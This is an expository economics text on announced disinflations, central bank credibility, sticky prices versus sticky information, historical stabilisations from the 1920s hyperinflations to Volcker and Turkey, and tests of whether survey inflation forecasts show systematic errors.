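One possible explanation is that people don't believe the bank. Ball (1992) combined staggered prices with a bank that may not finish the disinflation it has promised, and found that the announcement lowers expected output if credibility is low enough. In an example with k equal to 1, inflation has just fallen from 10 to 8 per cent and the bank promises 6 per cent next year. People think the bank will keep its word with probability q, and otherwise expect inflation to return to 10 per cent, so they forecast 10 − 4q and the output gap is 4q − 2. Full belief produces the boom, with output 2 per cent above normal. Output is normal if q is one half, and 1 per cent below normal if q is one quarter. As with the half-believed rise to 10 per cent, none of this requires a systematic error.

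Ascari and Rankin (2000), in *Staggered Wages and Output Dynamics under Disinflation*, found another reason for a slump, even when everyone believes the announcement. Lower expected inflation makes cash more attractive to hold because it loses value more slowly. If people want more cash before the central bank has changed the money supply, they spend less. Ball had left this effect out by assuming spending is always proportional to the money supply. Earlier economists knew about it but thought it was small. Ascari and Rankin derived the demand for money from people's preferences instead of assuming it, and found that both announced and unannounced disinflations cause slumps.

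Their answer depends on the bank controlling the money supply. Most central banks in rich countries now set an interest rate and supply whatever money people want at that rate, so a change in the demand for cash does not affect output. In *Disinflationary Booms?*, Merkl (2013) simulated such a bank announcing, a year in advance, a cut in its inflation target from 1 per cent to zero. Firms slow their price rises at once. The bank is still aiming for 1 per cent, so it responds to the lower inflation by cutting interest rates, and output rises by almost a quarter of a per cent. Output still rises if firms that cannot reset their prices raise them automatically by up to about half of past inflation.

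Merkl knew of no case study of a credibly announced disinflation by a central bank that targets inflation. The predicted boom is strange, but past recessions do not directly refute it, because the public may have doubted that the bank would follow through. Such doubt is a reasonable explanation for those recessions, provided economists measure it using evidence other than the recessions themselves.

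### Slow information instead of slow prices

Mankiw and Reis (2002), in *Sticky Information Versus Sticky Prices*, traced the problem to the structure of Calvo's model. Prices adjust slowly in that model, but inflation can change at once because firms that reset their prices respond immediately to what they expect. Mankiw and Reis proposed a model in which every firm changes its price every quarter, but only a share s of firms update their information and make a new plan. The others follow their most recent plans.

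The firms' desired price is the same as in Calvo's model. A firm that last updated j quarters ago charges what it then expected its desired price to be now, so the average price is

pₜ = sΣⱼ(1 − s)ʲEₜ₋ⱼ(pₜ + cyₜ)

The sum runs over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If s is one quarter, 25 per cent of firms have current information, about 19 per cent have information a quarter old, about 14 per cent have information two quarters old, and so on. The corresponding equation for inflation is

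πₜ = (cs/(1 − s))yₜ + sΣⱼ(1 − s)ʲEₜ₋₁₋ⱼ(πₜ + cΔyₜ)

where Δyₜ is the change in the output gap since the last quarter. Calvo's curve contains today's forecast of the future, while this one contains past forecasts of today. Fischer's model had the same feature, but there the old forecasts matter because they are in contracts, and here because firms haven't revisited their plans.

Mankiw and Reis simulated an economy in which total spending has been growing by 10 per cent a year, or 2.5 per cent a quarter, and then stops growing. They set s at 0.25 and c at 0.1. In the first quarter after the change, 75 per cent of firms don't know that spending has stopped growing, and they raise prices by 2.5 per cent as planned. The other firms know, but because c is so small they care mainly about what their competitors charge, and they raise prices by about 2.2 per cent. The average price rises by 2.4 per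 cent while spending stays flat, so output falls by 2.4 per cent. If c were 1, the informed firms would not raise prices at all, and inflation would fall much faster.

When the halt is a surprise, the recession is deepest after six quarters and almost over after twenty. If the bank announces two years ahead that spending will stop growing, and everyone who hears believes it, nothing happens until spending stops growing. A recession then follows, but the total loss of output is about one fifth as large as after the surprise. About nine tenths of firms have updated their plans by the time spending stops growing, since only 0.75⁸, or 10 per cent, would have missed eight successive quarterly chances.

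Mankiw and Reis also compared the models with a well-known pattern in American data from 1960 to 1999, when inflation tended to rise if output was above trend. The last column of the table gives the correlation between output and the change in inflation over a year centred on the same date.

| | Sudden halt | Halt announced two years ahead | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvo pricing | No loss of output | Boom | −0.13 |
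| Slow information | Recession | Recession, one fifth of the cost | 0.43 |
| Backward-looking | Recession | The same recession | 0.99 |
| American data | | | 0.38 to 0.48 |

The match is impressive for such a simple model, although Mankiw and Reis note that adding supply shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, would probably lower the predicted correlations. Their model also avoids a problem that Bennett McCallum had found in Calvo's. Calvo's forward-looking curve implies that a central bank could keep output high forever by lowering inflation a little every year, and McCallum thought it implausible that any pattern of money creation could permanently enrich a country. When information spreads slowly, only surprises move output. Every firm eventually learns of a permanent policy, so the policy can't keep output high forever.

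The model's weakest point is its claim that firms change their prices every quarter, because the median firm in Blinder's survey reported changing them once a year. Mankiw and Reis cite a case study of a large manufacturer by Zbaracki and colleagues, who found that printing and distributing price lists made up little of the cost of a price change. Gathering information, deciding and negotiating cost far more. This supports the idea that thinking is expensive, but those costs could equally lead a firm to leave its price alone.

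It is debatable whether a firm that follows an old plan makes systematic errors, and equally debatable for people who limit their attention. Mankiw and Reis treat expectations as rational but infrequently updated. They concede that a fixed rate of updating is only an approximation, because people follow exceptional events more closely, such as the reforms that end a hyperinflation.

### Testing the forward-looking curve

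*Inflation Targets, Credibility, and Persistence In a Simple Sticky-Price Framework* (Rudd and Whelan, 2003) rebuts one criticism of Calvo's curve. It adds a changing inflation target to a standard model with forward-looking prices and compares the model's behaviour with the evidence. Mankiw had argued that the curve predicts a boom after every tightening of monetary policy, when the data show a slump. Rudd and Whelan reply that inflation falls permanently in his example, so the example describes a lower inflation target, whereas the studies he cited measured temporary rises in interest rates. In their model, a temporary rise lowers both output and inflation, as it should.

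They also found that Ball's costless boom depends on firms caring as much about future profits as about present ones. If firms discount the future, the curve becomes

πₜ = βEₜπₜ₊₁ + kyₜ, with β slightly below 1

At a constant inflation rate π, the output gap is (1 − β)π/k, so permanently lower inflation means permanently lower output. Rudd and Whelan simulated a two-percentage-point cut in the inflation target, announced in advance and spread over ten quarters, with β at 0.99. Output jumped and later settled slightly below its starting level.

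When the public was slow to believe the new target, the model behaved more like real disinflations. Rudd and Whelan cut the target by two points at once but let people lower their estimate of it by only 0.2 points a quarter. Output fell immediately, while inflation came down gradually, staying close to the rate people believed the bank was targeting.

The model still predicts that inflation falls too soon after interest rates rise. Rudd and Whelan simulated a rise in interest rates that fades by a tenth each quarter, and inflation fell most in the first quarter. Estimates from actual data show a delayed and gradual fall. Doubt about the bank's target cannot explain this delay in general, because it delays the fall only while people are learning about a new policy. In the United States, however, inflation was about as persistent before and after the disinflation of the early 1980s under Paul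 Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, as during it.

Rudd and Whelan suspect that people forecast inflation by a rule of thumb based on its recent behaviour. They accept that this violates strict rational expectations, but think it could be reasonable where policy is not fully credible and people disagree about how best to forecast inflation. Such a rule would meet the demand for a specific alternative to the default assumption. But the timing evidence is inconsistent with a combination of assumptions, including randomly timed price changes and immediate access to news, and doesn't show which of them is wrong. Mankiw and Reis find a similar delay, with inflation responding most after seven quarters, in a model where firms' forecasts are unbiased given the information they last looked at. Data on output and inflation therefore can't show whether people forecast badly or just update their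 forecasts rarely, so evidence on the forecasts themselves is needed.

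## What people did when governments announced an inflation policy

After an announcement, an economist can ask who heard it, what they expected and what they did. The answers help separate three explanations for a slow response. People who heard the announcement but didn't believe it will keep forecasting something like the old inflation rate. People who believed it but couldn't act on it will forecast the new rate while their wages or prices lag behind. People who never noticed it won't be able to say what the policy is.

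### How four hyperinflations ended

In the early 1920s the governments of Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany spent far more than they collected in taxes, and their central banks printed money to cover the difference. Sargent (1982), in *The Ends of Four Big Inflations*, used these countries to argue against the common view that American inflation had momentum because workers and firms expected past inflation to continue. One widely cited estimate was that cutting American inflation by one percentage point would cost $220 billion of output, nearly 9 per cent of a year's total. Sargent thought people expected high inflation because the government's plans for borrowing and creating money gave them good reason to, so a believable change in those plans could stop inflation quickly.

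Austria is his clearest case. In late August 1922 the Council of the League of Nations began serious negotiations over Austria's finances. In agreements signed on 2 October, Austria was promised a large foreign loan. In return it agreed to stop running large deficits, accept an outside commissioner to monitor its compliance, and set up a central bank that could not finance the government by printing money. The currency had stopped falling in August, before the details were published. Retail prices rose by 82 per cent in September and then stopped rising. Someone who expected the latest rate to continue would have forecast another 82 per cent rise in October, but prices fell by 8 per cent.

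Austria's inflation stopped in 1922 even though the notes in circulation tripled between August and December. Sargent argues that Austrians had been holding foreign currency to avoid losses on their own currency, and wanted crowns again once crowns looked safe. The new central bank also issued notes against gold, foreign assets and commercial loans, instead of government debt that nobody expected taxes to repay.

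The other three inflations stopped just as suddenly. Hungary had a similar League scheme, while Poland began its reform without a foreign loan. Germany's decree of 15 October 1923 capped the new bank's lending to the government, which was then paying for nearly everything with new money. The table shows the factor by which prices rose in the three months before each inflation ended and in the three months after, calculated from Sargent's price indexes.

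| Country | Prices stop rising | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | September 1922 | 5.9 | 0.87 |
| Hungary | March 1924 | 2.9 | 1.06 |
| Poland | January 1924 | 8.8 | 1.00 |
| Germany | December 1923 | 53,000 | 0.96 |

Adaptive forecasters could not have behaved like this. But people did not respond to every promise. Earlier attempts to stabilize the currency in Hungary and Germany failed, and Sargent attributes this to governments taking isolated measures without changing how they financed themselves. Contracts can't have slowed price changes much, because German prices were rising by 500 per cent a week in October 1923 and nobody signs a two-year wage contract in such a currency. These episodes are therefore about as close as history comes to the example in which everyone hears the announcement, believes it and can adjust.

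### What the stabilisations cost

Sargent described the economic harm from Austria's stabilisation as minor. The number of people drawing unemployment benefit there rose from 8,700 in December 1921 to 83,000 a year later and 167,000 in March 1923, then fell to 76,000 by November. He acknowledged that he could not separate the effect of the stabilisation from that of the collapse of the Austro-Hungarian empire. In Poland, unemployment rose from about 68,000 to 101,000 in the month prices stopped rising, and reached 160,000 by August. The Hungarian figures start only after the stabilisation. German output rose from 54 per cent of its 1913 level in 1923 to 77 per cent in 1924, but France occupied the industrial Ruhr in 1923 and German workers there went on strike.

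He was comparing these losses with the $220 billion estimate, and almost any loss would look small beside it. Austrian inflation averaged 10,000 per cent a year before it ended. If each point of reduction took 9 per cent of a year's output, Austria should have lost about 900 years of production by stopping it. The momentum estimate therefore can't hold for hyperinflations, but the actual losses could still have amounted to a bad recession.

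Wicker (1986), in *Terminating Hyperinflation in the Dismembered Habsburg Monarchy*, constructed monthly unemployment rates. Unemployment peaked at just under 13 per cent in Poland, 12 per cent or probably higher in Hungary, and 7 per cent in Austria. He concluded that ending hyperinflation had significant effects on employment.

Garber (1981), in *Transition from Inflation to Price Stability*, asked whether disbelief was to blame in Germany. He compared the interest rate on ordinary one-month loans with the yield on gold bonds, which protected lenders against inflation. The gap between them roughly measures the inflation lenders expected. It implied 20 to 30 per cent a year in the spring of 1924, a tiny fraction of what Germans had just lived through, and almost none by the end of the year. Garber dates full belief in the new policy to April 1925 at the latest.

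The worst slump came after that, even though people had the forecast right. Between June 1925 and January 1926 unemployment among union members rose from 3.5 to 22.6 per cent, and industrial production fell by a fifth in less than a year.

Garber blames the investment that the inflation had subsidized. The central bank had lent to heavy industry at interest rates far below inflation, which amounted to a subsidy. Wholesale prices, which include those of steel and machinery, roughly doubled relative to the cost of living, and firms built plants that made sense only at those prices. Once the subsidy ended, mining, steel and shipbuilding companies scrapped recently built equipment, and many firms went bankrupt. The unsuitable plants limited what their owners could do, much as a lease limits a tenant, but the Phillips curve does not include this constraint.

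The slump of 1925 came a year and a half after the stabilisation, which weakens the case that the stabilisation caused it. Cheap credit from the central bank, and then foreign loans, kept inefficient plants open in the meantime, but Garber could not say why firms used the money that way. The slump may have had nothing to do with the stabilisation, but no other industrial country had a similar slump in those years.

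People in Poland would have done better to doubt the 1924 reform, which James (2024), in *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe*, describes as a "premature celebration". The harvest failed, a tariff war with Germany cut coal exports, and the central bank's foreign reserves fell from 269 million złotys to 70 million during 1925. The government resigned that November. By Sargent's figures, the currency settled in 1926 at about 72 per cent of its 1924 value, with prices about 50 per cent higher. A Pole who gave the reform an even chance of succeeding in January 1924 would not have been making an obvious mistake.

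### The American disinflation after 1979

When Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979, inflation was 9 per cent and rising. The Fed had tightened policy several times in the previous two decades, and each time inflation had soon moved higher. In October Volcker announced that the Fed would put more weight on controlling the money supply. Goodfriend and King (2005), in *The Incredible Volcker Disinflation*, point out that the Fed dropped this effort in mid-1980, when a recession began. The sustained attempt started around the end of that year, when the Fed raised its main interest rate to 19 per cent. Inflation fell from over 10 per cent in early 1981 to 4 per cent by the end of 1983.

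Investors knew about the policy. But between early 1981 and mid-1982, while inflation was falling below 6 per cent, the yield on ten-year government bonds rose from about 13 to over 14 per cent. Goodfriend and King interpret this as a sign that investors expected high inflation to return. The minutes of the bank's policy committee support this interpretation. Its members treated bond yields as a measure of their own credibility, and thought the public's scepticism was understandable given the bank's record.

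Bond yields are imperfect evidence of expected inflation, since they also include the real return lenders demand, which can rise for other reasons. In Goodfriend and King's own model, people who expect output to recover soon demand higher real interest rates.

The Volcker disinflation reduced output by a total of about 20 per cent of one year's production, spread over several years. Estimates that Arthur Okun collected in 1978, before the disinflation, ranged from 6 to 18 per cent for each point of inflation, or 36 to 108 per cent for a six-point fall. Some economists therefore credit Volcker's credibility for the small loss. Goodfriend and King argue that the loss was large because people doubted him. Both can be right, because the first group compares the loss with the larger one that adaptive forecasts implied, while Goodfriend and King compare it with the smaller one that full belief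 implied.

Their model uses the forward-looking Phillips curve, in which output depends on current inflation minus the inflation people expect next. Inflation falls from 10 to 4 per cent over ten quarters, and people think the plan may collapse and send it back to 10. They give it no chance of success in the first year, and their confidence then rises steadily over three years. After two years inflation is 5.2 per cent and the plan calls for 4.6 next quarter, but people believe in it only to the extent of one third. They expect

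⅓ × 4.6 + ⅔ × 10 = 8.2

This is 3 points above current inflation, and output is far below normal. The slump is at its worst around this time, as it was in the United States.

Goodfriend and King assumed that path of beliefs rather than deriving it, so the fit shows only that doubt could have caused the recession. *Imperfect Credibility and Inflation Persistence* (Erceg and Levin, 2001) derives beliefs from a model in which people see policy change but have to work out whether the change is lasting or temporary, and in which wage and price contracts overlap. With rational expectations throughout, the model reproduces the path of output and inflation under Volcker and gives an output loss close to the estimated one. Surveys of professional forecasters from the early 1980s provide a check on how quickly people learned that does not depend on the recession.

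This one episode is not enough to tell whether the doubt was excessive. Inflation forecasts stayed too high for years, but the Federal Reserve had abandoned earlier attempts to lower inflation, most recently in 1980, and a forecaster who took those attempts into account would have expected it to give up again.

### Spending that people could see coming

In *Price Inertia and Policy Ineffectiveness in the United States, 1890-1980* (1982), Robert Gordon used 90 years of American data to test Sargent and Wallace's claim that a policy change that people anticipate changes only prices. He worked with total spending in money terms, which is prices multiplied by output.

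He predicted each quarter's growth in spending from past interest rates and past growth in spending, money and prices. He treated the predicted part as anticipated and the rest as a surprise, then measured how much of each part went into inflation and how much into output. If Sargent and Wallace were right, all of the anticipated part should have gone into inflation in the same quarter.

Gordon found that when total spending changed, 9 to 12 percent of the change went into prices at first in every period he examined, and the other 88 to 91 percent went into output. Prices caught up later because current inflation depended heavily on past inflation. This dependence grew over time, with the combined weight on past inflation rising from 0.40 for 1892 to 1929 to 1.06 for 1954 to 1980. Gordon suggests that one reason was the three-year wage contracts that became common after the Second World War.

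Sargent and Wallace assumed both that people forecast rationally and that prices adjust at once, and his result is evidence against the second assumption. He did not conclude that Americans forecast badly, because a rational forecaster who knows that prices respond slowly to spending will expect them to respond slowly. For that reason he objected to economists who called the Sargent and Wallace result "the rational expectations approach".

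However, Gordon did not ask anyone what they anticipated. In his paper, "anticipated" means predictable by an equation, and some of the public may not have made that prediction. His data cannot distinguish a shopkeeper who knew that spending would rise but had already printed the price list from one who had no idea. His equations also used hindsight. For example, he predicted spending in late 1970 with an equation fitted to data running up to 1980. He cites another economist's work, which compared forecasts made with and without such hindsight and found that it mattered little.

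The test rejects instant adjustment but can't show whether people were constrained or failed to notice. During the First World War, a much larger share of the change in spending showed up immediately in prices. Gordon left this as a puzzle for theorists. The hyperinflations suggest that firms and workers may give up slow-moving prices when waiting to adjust them becomes expensive.

### Inflation targets and professional forecasters

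Since 1990, many central banks have adopted inflation targeting, in which the bank publishes an inflation target and commits to reaching it. In *Targeting Inflation Expectations?*, Duggal studied 32 countries that adopted it, using a 1991–2019 survey of professional forecasters' views on inflation six months ahead.

Duggal separated the date an inflation target was adopted, when it took effect, from the date it was announced, when the new regime first came up in the minutes of the central bank's policy meetings. Earlier studies had treated these dates as one, but the announcement can come some time before adoption. If forecasters believed the bank, they might change their forecasts at the announcement.

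Forecasts changed very little after the announcement. They shifted slightly two quarters later, and the shift was gone by the third. In countries where price stability was the central bank's only objective, forecast errors shrank after adoption because inflation changed, rather than because forecasters behaved differently. Controlling for how transparent each central bank was did not alter the main result.

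Duggal also estimated the rule that forecasters seemed to follow. After adoption, they gave the target a weight of about 0.11 and past inflation the remaining 0.89. As a rough illustration, if past inflation pointed to 8 per cent and the bank announced a target of 3 per cent, they would forecast 0.11 × 3 + 0.89 × 8, or about 7.5 per cent.

These people follow central banks for a living, so they can't have missed the news, and no contract stops them from revising a forecast. Even so, the weight of 0.11 is weak evidence that they doubted the bank, because the forecasts look only six months ahead. A bank that wants to bring inflation down from 8 to 3 per cent will usually take years, so someone who fully believed it would still forecast close to 8 for the next half-year. Refet Gürkaynak and colleagues, who used financial market prices, did find that targets anchored expectations over longer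 horizons. The weight is better evidence that, over short periods, inflation tends to move before forecasts do.

### Announcements aimed at households

Households have less reason than forecasters to follow a central bank, but some announcements reach them. In November 2005 the new German government said it would raise value-added tax, the country's main sales tax, from 16 to 19 per cent at the start of 2007, which gave people more than a year's notice. If shops passed on the whole rise, a washing machine that cost €1,000 in December 2006 would cost €1,026 in January.

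The economists Francesco D'Acunto, Daniel Hoang and Michael Weber compared German households with similar households in other European countries before Germany raised its value-added tax in 2007. Germans' inflation expectations rose during 2006, and their willingness to buy durable goods such as furniture and appliances rose by 34 per cent relative to the comparison group. Buying early saved money because interest rates did not rise to match the expected inflation. The European Central Bank sets rates for the whole euro area, and only Germany was raising the tax.

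In this case the public noticed, believed and acted, as the default assumption predicts. The change was unusually easy to understand, because a law fixed the date and every shopper would see the result. The same economists later found that the European Central Bank's 2013 promise to keep interest rates low had no comparable effect on households, although it was also meant to raise expected inflation and encourage spending.

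The Bank of Japan tried to raise inflation by announcing a target of 2 per cent in January 2013, after years of flat or falling prices. In April, under a new governor, it promised to reach the target in about two years and began buying government bonds on a very large scale. Inflation rose to about 1.5 per cent in the spring of 2014, excluding the effect of a sales-tax increase, but was back near zero in 2015. Anyone who believed the bank and forecast 2 per cent would have been further off than someone who expected little change.

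In a review published in 2016, the Bank of Japan blamed its failure to reach 2 per cent inflation on the fall in oil prices and weak demand after the consumption tax rise, among other things. It also concluded that people in Japan form their expectations largely from past inflation. That may be true, but expectations would look much the same if people doubted a bank that had never kept inflation near 2 per cent. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people whether they knew of the target and how likely they thought the bank was to meet it.

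Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and colleagues were already surveying American households every day when the Federal Reserve announced average inflation targeting on 27 August 2020. Under this strategy, after a period of inflation below 2 per cent, the Fed would aim for inflation moderately above 2 per cent for a while. The share of respondents who said they had heard news about monetary policy rose very slightly and fell back within days. Those who had heard such news were no better than the others at picking out the new strategy from a list.

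Most households failed to notice the new strategy. The economists then ran a version of the forecast test from the tenant example, giving the information to households chosen at random. Households told about the new strategy changed their expectations no differently from those told about the old one, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Some people may have doubted the bank, and others may not have seen what the strategy meant for prices. The promised change was also small, perhaps half a percentage point of inflation for a year or two, and a household could sensibly decide it wasn't worth thinking about.

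### Turkey's disinflation

Turkish inflation peaked at about 75 per cent in May 2024, and high interest rates then began to bring it down. The central bank's medium-term target is 5 per cent. In November 2024, when inflation was about 47 per cent, the bank forecast 21 per cent for the end of 2025. It also publishes what households, firms and financial market participants expect inflation to be a year ahead, so their forecasts can be compared with the bank's projected path.

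Inflation was about 31 per cent in November 2025. The table compares this with the forecasts made a year earlier, rounded to whole numbers, and also gives the forecasts for November 2026 from Hürriyet Daily News' *Households’ 12-month-ahead inflation expectations ease in November* (2026).

| Group | Forecast, November 2024 | Error | Forecast, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 64 | −33 | 43.24 |
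| Firms | 48 | −17 | 31.70 |
| Market participants | 27 | +4 | 24.04 |

Everyone was right to expect more inflation than the central bank forecast, since its forecast was about 10 points too low. Market participants came close but still expected slightly too little. Firms expected inflation to stay at about its rate at the time, as someone would who didn't believe the bank at all.

Disbelief in the policy can't explain the households' answers. Someone who thought it would achieve nothing should have said 47 per cent, but households said 64. They may judge inflation by the prices they notice most. In November 2026 they named fuel and energy, and food, as the goods whose prices had risen fastest and would keep rising fastest. If they do judge inflation this way, part of their error arises because the official index covers much more than fuel and food.

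Turkish households' inflation forecasts have since fallen slowly, by about 21 points in two years. Only 16 per cent of households expected inflation to fall over the next twelve months. Households' savings plans are consistent with that, as 41.8 per cent said they would put money into gold and 36.5 per cent into property. People often buy both to protect their savings when they expect prices to rise, though Turks also have a long tradition of saving in gold.

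The November 2026 inflation forecasts of households and market participants differ by 19 percentage points, and the outcome will be known in late 2027. If inflation is then near 24 per cent, households will again have overestimated it by a wide margin, and the direction of their error will have been predictable from their earlier ones.

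## Whether measured inflation forecasts show systematic errors

Turkish households have overestimated inflation by a wide margin, but a few years of data from one country are not enough to tell a systematic error from bad luck. Several American surveys have much longer records. The Livingston survey has collected economists' forecasts since 1946, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected forecasts from about 40 experts every quarter since 1968. The University of Michigan asks at least 500 households a month how they expect prices to change.

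### Outcomes compared with forecasts

The simplest test is whether forecast errors average zero, and professional inflation forecasts pass it. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) report an average error of −0.06 percentage points between 1968 and 2016 for the GDP price index, which covers everything the country produces. For consumer prices, where the data start in 1981, the average was −0.26 percentage points. Neither average is reliably different from zero.

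Errors can average zero and still be systematic, as in the cobweb market. In 1969 Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a stricter test, which is to regress the outcome on the forecast:

πₜ = α + βπᵉₜ + uₜ

One test for systematic errors fits the line inflation = α + β × forecast. If there are no systematic errors, α is 0 and β is 1, so inflation averages 2 per cent after forecasts of 2 and 6 per cent after forecasts of 6. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, ran this regression on the Bank of Korea's forecasts since 1999. For forecasts made four quarters ahead, α was 1.56 and β was 0.42. The bank's average forecast was about 2.5 per cent, which corresponds to inflation of about 2.6 on this line, so the average error was close to zero. But a forecast of 3.5 corresponds to inflation of only about 3, and a forecast of 1.5 to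 about 2.2.

The bank's forecasts for up to three quarters ahead passed both tests. Seong and Lee then separated the periods when inflation was below the bank's target from those when it was above. The forecasts for one quarter ahead and three quarters ahead were too high when inflation was below target and too low when it was above, and these errors had cancelled out when the periods were combined. Adjusting the forecasts for the bank's earlier errors generally made them more accurate. The sample is small, with only ten of the three-quarter-ahead forecasts made when inflation was above target. A central bank may also prefer to publish forecasts close to its target, whatever it privately expects.

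American results depend heavily on the period. Andolfatto and colleagues reproduce Lloyd Thomas's regressions on the Livingston survey:

| Period | α | β | Average inflation after a forecast of 4 | Does the survey pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1980 | 0.62 | 1.29 | 5.78 | No |
| 1980–1997 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 3.65 | No |
| 1960–1997 | 0.13 | 1.12 | 4.61 | Yes |

Economists predicted too little inflation while it was rising and too much while it was falling. According to Brad DeLong, private forecasters underestimated inflation and expected it to fall in every year of the 1970s. Over the whole period, these errors roughly offset each other.

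Economists can also regress forecast errors on anything else forecasters could have known, such as interest rates or oil prices, but testing many variables makes false rejections likely. If each test wrongly rejects a sound forecast 5 per cent of the time, someone who tries 20 unrelated variables has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false rejection.

### Errors compared with revisions

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, reduce this danger by letting theory choose the variable. They use the latest revision, which is the change since the previous survey in the average forecast for the same future period:

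outcome − new forecast = c + β(new forecast − old forecast) + u

Suppose c is 0 and β is 1, and the average forecast for next year has just risen from 2 to 3 per cent. The regression predicts an error of plus one point, and therefore inflation of 4 per cent. Forecasters raised their forecast only half as much as they should have, which economists call under-reaction. If β were −½, the predicted outcome would be 2.5 per cent and forecasters would have over-reacted. If β were zero, the revision would not help predict the error.

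The table gives estimates from the article's 2010 working-paper version, in which Coibion and Gorodnichenko compared several groups.

| Whose average forecast | Period | β | Predicted inflation after a revision from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters | 1969–2010 | 1.23 | 4.2 |
| Economists at commercial banks | 1969–2010 | 0.82 | 3.8 |
| Economists at non-financial firms | 1969–2010 | 0.62 | 3.6 |
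| Economists at universities | 1969–2010 | 0.45 | 3.4 |
| Households | 1982–2009 | 0.74 | 3.7 |
| Financial markets | 1982–2009 | 2.01 | 5.0 |

Every coefficient is positive, although those for universities and financial markets are imprecise. The figure for firms comes from company economists, not from the managers who set prices. Households in the Michigan survey forecast inflation only for the coming year, so their successive forecasts cover slightly different periods. Coibion and Gorodnichenko therefore measured how household forecasts moved after unexpected changes in oil prices, and used the same method for financial markets.

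They also pooled professional forecasts of five economic variables in twelve rich countries, including the United States, and found a coefficient of 0.69. The coefficient was positive in every country, from about 0.3 in Canada to almost 1 in Spain.

The coefficient on revisions, β, measures only how far forecasts move. If a household always expects two points more inflation than the best forecast, its revisions are exactly right, so β is zero and the whole mistake appears in the constant, c, which is −2. A group can therefore have a β of zero and still be wrong in the same direction every year.

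### Why an average can lag when no individual wastes information

An average forecast can under-react to news even if every forecaster makes good use of what they know. Suppose half of all forecasters look at the news each quarter, as in Mankiw and Reis's model of slow information, and everyone has been expecting 2 per cent inflation. News arrives that makes 4 per cent the best forecast. Half now forecast 4 and the others still forecast 2, so the average forecast rises from 2 to 3. Inflation then averages 4. The average forecast has risen by one point and is still one point too low, so β is 1.

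More generally, if a share s of forecasters update each quarter,

β = (1 − s)/s

The estimate of 1.23 for professionals implies that s is about 0.45, which means a forecaster updates every six to seven months on average. It is hard to believe that people who forecast for a living literally update so rarely.

The average forecast can also lag when everyone follows the news constantly but each person sees something slightly different. Suppose half of the movement in each forecaster's reading of inflation is real and half is noise, so forecasters do best by moving their forecasts halfway to the new reading. The true rate rises from 2 to 4. One forecaster reads 5 and moves from 2 to 3.5, while another reads 3 and moves from 2 to 2.5. Their average forecast is 3, again one point too low.

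The average forecast can have a predictable error even when no individual forecaster makes a systematic one. Suppose forecasters have noisy readings of inflation, and when one forecaster's reading jumps by three points, inflation has on average risen by only 1.5. Raising the forecast by more than 1.5 points would then usually be a mistake. Across many forecasters the noise cancels out, but each has raised their forecast by only half the change in their reading. Anyone who saw the average forecast rise by one point would therefore know that inflation had risen by two. Forecasters can't use the average in time because they submit their forecasts before it is published. Christopher Crowe calculated that correcting the average for this error would have cut its squared errors by only about 5 per cent between 2007 and 2009.

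Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Recent inflation, interest rates, oil prices and unemployment each helped to predict professionals' errors, but only unemployment still did once Coibion and Gorodnichenko accounted for the latest forecast revision. Under-reaction also varies with how much attention the news deserves. It was weakest around 1983 and 1984, after a turbulent decade, and grew as the economy became more stable. It disappeared from professional forecasts after the highly visible attacks of 11 September 2001. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (2008) that average errors take about six months to a year to halve after more ordinary shocks.

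### Individual forecasters

If slow or noisy information were the whole explanation, a forecaster's revisions would not predict their own errors. Bordalo and colleagues tested this on 22 series of professional forecasts, covering inflation, output, interest rates and other variables. The average forecast under-reacted in 17 of the 22. Individuals over-reacted in 14, and in 8 of those the result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

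| Forecast of | β, average forecast | β, individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GDP price index | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Consumer prices | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Output | 0.44 | −0.15 |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 | −0.59 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |

The evidence that individuals over-react is weak for inflation. The coefficient for the GDP price index is positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero. The coefficient for consumer prices is negative but small, and falls just short of statistical significance. By that estimate, a forecaster who raises a forecast from 2 to 3 per cent should expect inflation of about 2.8 per cent. Over-reaction is clearest in other series, such as government spending. For unemployment and short-term interest rates, individuals under-react to their own news, which noise in the information cannot explain.

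Individual over-reaction and average under-reaction can occur together. Suppose the two earlier forecasters, who read 5 and 3 when the true rate had risen from 2 to 4, both react 50 per cent too strongly, which is about what Bordalo and colleagues estimate. Their forecasts move to 4.25 and 2.75. The average is 3.5, still half a point too low, because each person reacts only to their own reading. But the first forecaster, whose reading jumped by three points, raises their forecast by 2.25, while the average forecast rises by 1.5. Over many quarters, the errors of someone who reacts this way will be predictable from their own revisions, and a forecaster with good records could correct them.

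### Too little at first, too much later

Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, reconcile the findings differently, by tracing how average forecasts of inflation and unemployment changed over time after the shocks that cause most of the movement in each. Forecasts moved too little at first, then overshot because forecasters expected the effects to be larger and longer-lasting than they were.

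For example, a shock might push inflation 2 points above normal, with the effect halving every year. People who have noticed the shock expect 80 per cent of the effect to carry over from each year to the next, while those who haven't expect normal inflation.

| Forecast made in | Inflation above normal | Share who have noticed | Average forecast for next year | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
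| Year 1 | 2 | ¼ | 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Year 2 | 1 | ¾ | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Year 3 | 0.5 | All | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

In the first year after a shock, most people haven't heard the news, which hides the mistake of those who have, who expect too much of the shock to last. By the third year everyone knows about the shock and makes this mistake. Regressions of forecast errors on revisions give more weight to the early years and so show under-reaction, while regressions of errors on current inflation give more weight to the later years and show over-reaction.

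Angeletos and colleagues also found that one forecaster's revisions help predict other forecasters' errors, which suggests that forecasters have different information. Adaptive forecasting would also make the average forecast slow to respond to news, but it would make individuals equally slow to respond to their own news, and in the inflation data they are not.

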